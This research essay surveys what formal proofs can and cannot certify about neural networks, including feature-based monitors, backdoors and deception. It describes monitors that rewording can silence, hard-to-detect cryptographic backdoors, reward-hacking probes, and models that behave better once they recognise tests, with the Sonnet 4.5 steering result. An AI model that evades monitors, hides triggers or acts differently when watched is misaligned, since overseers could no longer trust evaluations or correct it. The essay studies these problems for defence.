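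| A vision system's output depends only on the runway markings | f(x′) is within δ of f(x) whenever both images have the same marking pixels | Every runway scene the aircraft could meet | Only for small pixel changes around chosen images |
| A circuit follows a given rule | C(x) = P(x), where the circuit C gives one answer and a program P for the rule gives the other | A list of prompts | Yes, in an altered GPT-2-sized model and a tiny transformer |
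| A monitor that reads internal features keeps its verdict when someone rewords a request | M(x′) = M(x) for every rewording x′ of x, where M is the verdict | Every rewording with the same meaning | No, but bounds exist for single layers |
| A model has no hidden trigger | B(f(x)) = 0, where B outputs 1 for bad behaviour | Every possible prompt | No |
| A model is not deceiving its overseers | None that researchers agree on | Every situation in use, including those where nobody is checking | No |

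### A decision, an image and a list of prompts

If a model records sex as one of two values, an auditor can check the claim about this protected attribute for a single applicant by running the model twice, once with each value. A verifier becomes useful when the attribute has a continuous range, such as age, or when the claim covers all possible applicants. To check a claim about all applicants, the verifier can compare two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in the protected attribute, much as Hadad and colleagues compare a circuit with its network.

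However, the formal statement is weaker than "the lender does not discriminate". Suppose a model never receives the applicant's ethnicity and rejects everyone from one district and no one else. If 90 percent of one ethnic group and 10 percent of another live there, the model rejects members of the first group nine times as often. The proof still succeeds, because changing an applicant's ethnicity cannot change the decision.

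The runway claim requires the marking pixels to be a sufficient reason for the output. Verifiers can check this for small image networks if the other pixels change only slightly, but a shadow, rain or a second aircraft changes many pixels by a large amount. The claim also assumes that someone has outlined the markings. An engineer can outline them by hand in ten photographs, but a claim about every runway scene needs a rule that finds them in any image. The obvious candidate is another neural network, which will make its own mistakes.

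Somani could prove the claim about a circuit because every part of it is explicit, including the answers to compare. In the quotation task, the only answers compared are the single and double quotation marks. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the circuit scoring a comma above both, because Somani claims nothing about the rest of the vocabulary. Somani also verified circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, on two tasks with 128 inputs each, without replacing any attention heads. But after Somani retrained the same design, the verifier could not determine for half of the inputs whether the answers were robust to small internal changes, although it found no wrong answer. Removing the model's normalisation step solved the problem. Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the training run as well as the task.

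### A monitor that reads internal features

Suppose a monitor blocks requests that activate features with dangerous labels. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, a request involving the word "culture" activates features about cultivating a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the strongest features are about workplace culture instead, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

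To measure this effect, Ladner and Althoff compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the overlap to 0.37 on average across layers, or about 11 of the 20 features. Rephrasing the whole sentence could reduce it to 0.13, or about 5 features. The overlap was higher for the autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, at 0.78 for a synonym and 0.54 for a rephrased sentence (about 18 and 14 features).

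A proof would have to cover every rewording. A sentence with ten content words and five synonyms for each has about 60 million (6¹⁰) versions. Ladner and Althoff propose enclosing the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a continuous region and combining the regions for all the words, which avoids listing every version. Verifiers cannot yet compute how a whole language model transforms such a region, so the actual certificates start from sampled activations at one layer.

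A monitor's verdict may be easier to certify than its list of strongest features. Suppose the monitor adds up two pathogen features and blocks the request if the total exceeds 3. If a verifier proves that one feature stays at or above 2.5 and the other at or above 1, the total is at least 3.5, so the request stays blocked even if both features drop out of the top 20. If the lower limits are 1 and 0, the total is only guaranteed to be at least 1, and the proof fails. None of the language-model studies in the earlier sections certifies a verdict of this kind.

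### Hidden triggers and deception

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input pattern that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. If the misbehaviour is specific, such as writing a command that deletes a user's files, a short program can recognise it, and the claim that the model has no such backdoor can be stated formally. The main difficulty is the number of inputs the claim must cover. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and a trigger could be longer.

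Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that an attacker could use cryptography to make a backdoor extremely hard to detect without knowing the trigger. This would limit proofs as well as tests. If no fast program could tell the tampered networks from the clean ones they resemble, a fast verifier that never certified a tampered network could certify at most a tiny share of those clean ones. If it certified more, its certificates could be used to tell the two groups apart. The limit applies to someone who has only the finished weights. A developer with a record of the training might be able to do more, and ARC hopes for the same advantage in estimating rare failures.

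Deception is harder still because it has no accepted formal definition. Roughly, a model deceives its overseers if it tries to make them believe something that it takes to be false, so a formal definition has to specify what "trying" and "taking something to be false" mean for a network. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem for a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying that rule requires a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs.

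One could define a function b that is meant to read a belief from the model's activations, then require the model's statements to agree with b on every input. A verifier might be able to check this for a small network. The proof would show that the statements agree with b, but someone would still have to show that b actually reads the model's beliefs.

Tests for deception can give misleading results because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's alignment tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the activations that they associated with awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly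 8 percent.

This experiment suggests the narrower claim that subtracting the vector changes the model's behaviour by at most δ, which can be stated without defining deception. The claim was false for Sonnet 4.5. Even a model that satisfies it could still deceive, for example by recognising tests in a way that the vector does not capture.

### Why a valid proof may not support the claim

A valid proof can still fall short of the safety claim because of how the property is defined, which domain is chosen, or how people label the network's internal features. These three gaps tend to be larger towards the bottom of the table.

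The specification gap is the difference between the property someone proves and the property people want. Its size depends heavily on the application. Engineers can write rules for avoiding collisions, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. They rank specifications on eight levels, from no specification to one that encodes everything people might want in every context. One of the middle levels uses a logical formula in which neural networks recognise concepts such as "person". The networks make it possible to write the formula, but its meaning then depends on them being right. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour through rules and data has fundamental, not just practical, limits.

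The domain gap arises when the system receives inputs that the proof does not cover. There is no gap for the single loan applicant, because the domain contains exactly the changes the auditor asked about. If the domain is a list of prompts, any prompt not on the list falls outside it. Deployment can also change the inputs. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car passes a million miles of tests, but human drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. A proof has some advantage over a test record because it states its domain exactly, but someone still has to notice when the system leaves that domain.

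The labelling gap is that a replacement network's certificate does not show whether a feature means what its label says. The certificate bounds the difference between two vectors of numbers without using the features' labels. If someone swapped the labels "pathogen" and "gardening", every certified bound would stay the same. This is a problem for a monitor for dangerous requests, which depends entirely on its labels. It is not a problem for the protected attribute in a loan application, because the lender defined that input before training the model.

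The replacement network may also lack the relevant feature. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq thought many people outside interpretability did not realise this, perhaps partly because almost all papers reported prediction loss on a linear scale, which can make a large drop in performance look small. An autoencoder could miss half or even nine-tenths of a model's features and still raise the loss only slightly.

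A certified bound limits how large a missing signal can be, but the limit may be loose. In GPT-2, a bound of 0.5 on each of the 768 entries allows a missing signal as long as 0.5 × √768, or about 14. A signal confined to one entry could be no longer than 0.5.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the most dangerous AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, and that testing alone cannot provide them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

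The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. For a system that designs medicines, the specification might limit how dangerous a proposed molecule can be, and the world model would have to predict the molecule's effects.

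Under the proposal, if the verifier can check each output, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the network that produced it. Explanations become necessary when the specification refers to something inside the network, such as a belief, or when engineers want to extract what the network has learned. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a toy example of extraction. An automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote its algorithm as Python code. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verifying programs, that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. Anyone who runs the code instead of the network does not need to know whether the code explains the network faithfully. The speaker also proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law bans the sale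 of drugs without them.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that such proofs would need complete symbolic rules for the real world, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like them. Even with complete rules, engineers could not measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In another FAR.AI talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker says that some proposals would take the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. The speaker supports writing software with formal proofs but doubts that doing so can replace safety work on general-purpose AI, partly because developers who built only such software would lose to competitors.

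Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001, this is 90 percent after 100 steps but 37 percent after 1,000. A system that acts for a long time therefore needs a very accurate model or a very cautious one. For human behaviour, they suggest a cautious model that includes a range of things people might do, all of which the verifier must cover. The wider this range, the fewer actions a verifier can prove safe.

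Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a plan needs only one route that works and an agent can correct its course along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. Their stronger argument is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that the resulting guarantee will be strong.

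In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provable safety replied that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they do not need to verify arbitrary ones. The same commenter expected AI to prove theorems as well as human PhDs by 2026 and to make many safety applications possible. AI systems have since passed that level, but better theorem proving does not fill the gaps in our knowledge of biology or define harm. Another commenter, who favours software that carries its own proofs, still found the provable safety proposals wildly unrealistic.

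Dickson's objection is weaker against proofs about explanations. A network's weights are a complete set of rules, and its developer has an exact copy, so proving that a circuit matches the network requires no model of physics. The objection applies again when someone uses that proof to argue that the deployed system will not cause harm.

### How developers use interpretability now

Developers currently use interpretability without proofs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work. The team now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

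One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

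Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in 2025, as Nanda and colleagues describe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this pragmatic approach with ambitious interpretability, whose supporters argue that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures. Proofs of faithfulness fit the ambitious goal better, but a pragmatic team could still use a proof to certify a single component.

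Some newer tools turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One learns to describe an activation vector in words, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model recognised an evaluation but did not mention it. Lindsey says that tools that turn activations into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

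The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A proof that the rebuilt vector is always close to the original would show that the description contains enough information for the second model to rebuild the vector. But a person might read the description differently, because joint training could give its words a meaning that only the two models share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods, which addresses this problem for individual cases.

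A simpler kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to score well on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

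### What a partial certificate could add

A linear probe would be the easiest monitor to certify. It multiplies each entry h_i of the activation vector by a weight w_i and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold t. If each entry can change by up to r_i, the alarm is certain to stay on when

Σ w_i·h_i − t > Σ |w_i|·r_i.

Suppose a probe on GPT-2 has 768 weights with an average absolute value of 0.05, and its score is 2 above the alarm threshold. If every activation entry can change by up to the same amount, the alarm is guaranteed to stay on when that amount is less than 2/(768 × 0.05), or about 0.05. In the boxes that Ladner and Althoff built from rewordings at layer 6, the widest entry typically varied by 0.69 in either direction. Most entries vary less than that, but a probe would probably need a larger margin, or small weights on the entries that vary most.

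Such a certificate adds little once the system is running, because the software can run the probe on each request and measure an autoencoder's actual error by comparing the original vector with the reconstruction. The certificate is more useful before release, because it covers requests that nobody has sent yet. It proves that no attacker can find a rewording within the domain that silences the alarm. If the proof fails, a search for counterexamples may find such a rewording, and the developers can then retrain the probe on it.

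A certificate could also support one step in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend quantified safety cases and describe a standard way of combining failure rates. If two monitors each miss one attack in 100 and their failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. As with ARC's estimates, the combined rate can be far too low if the failures are related, and two monitors that read the same model's activations may well fail together.

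A certified monitor would miss nothing within its domain, so developers would not need to assume independence there. Suppose tests suggest that 60 percent of reworded attacks fall inside the domain. If misses were otherwise equally common everywhere, the certificate would reduce the estimated rate by 60 percent, but only while attackers kept using the same kinds of wording. An attacker who knew the domain's limits would choose a rewording outside it, where the developers would have only their test results.
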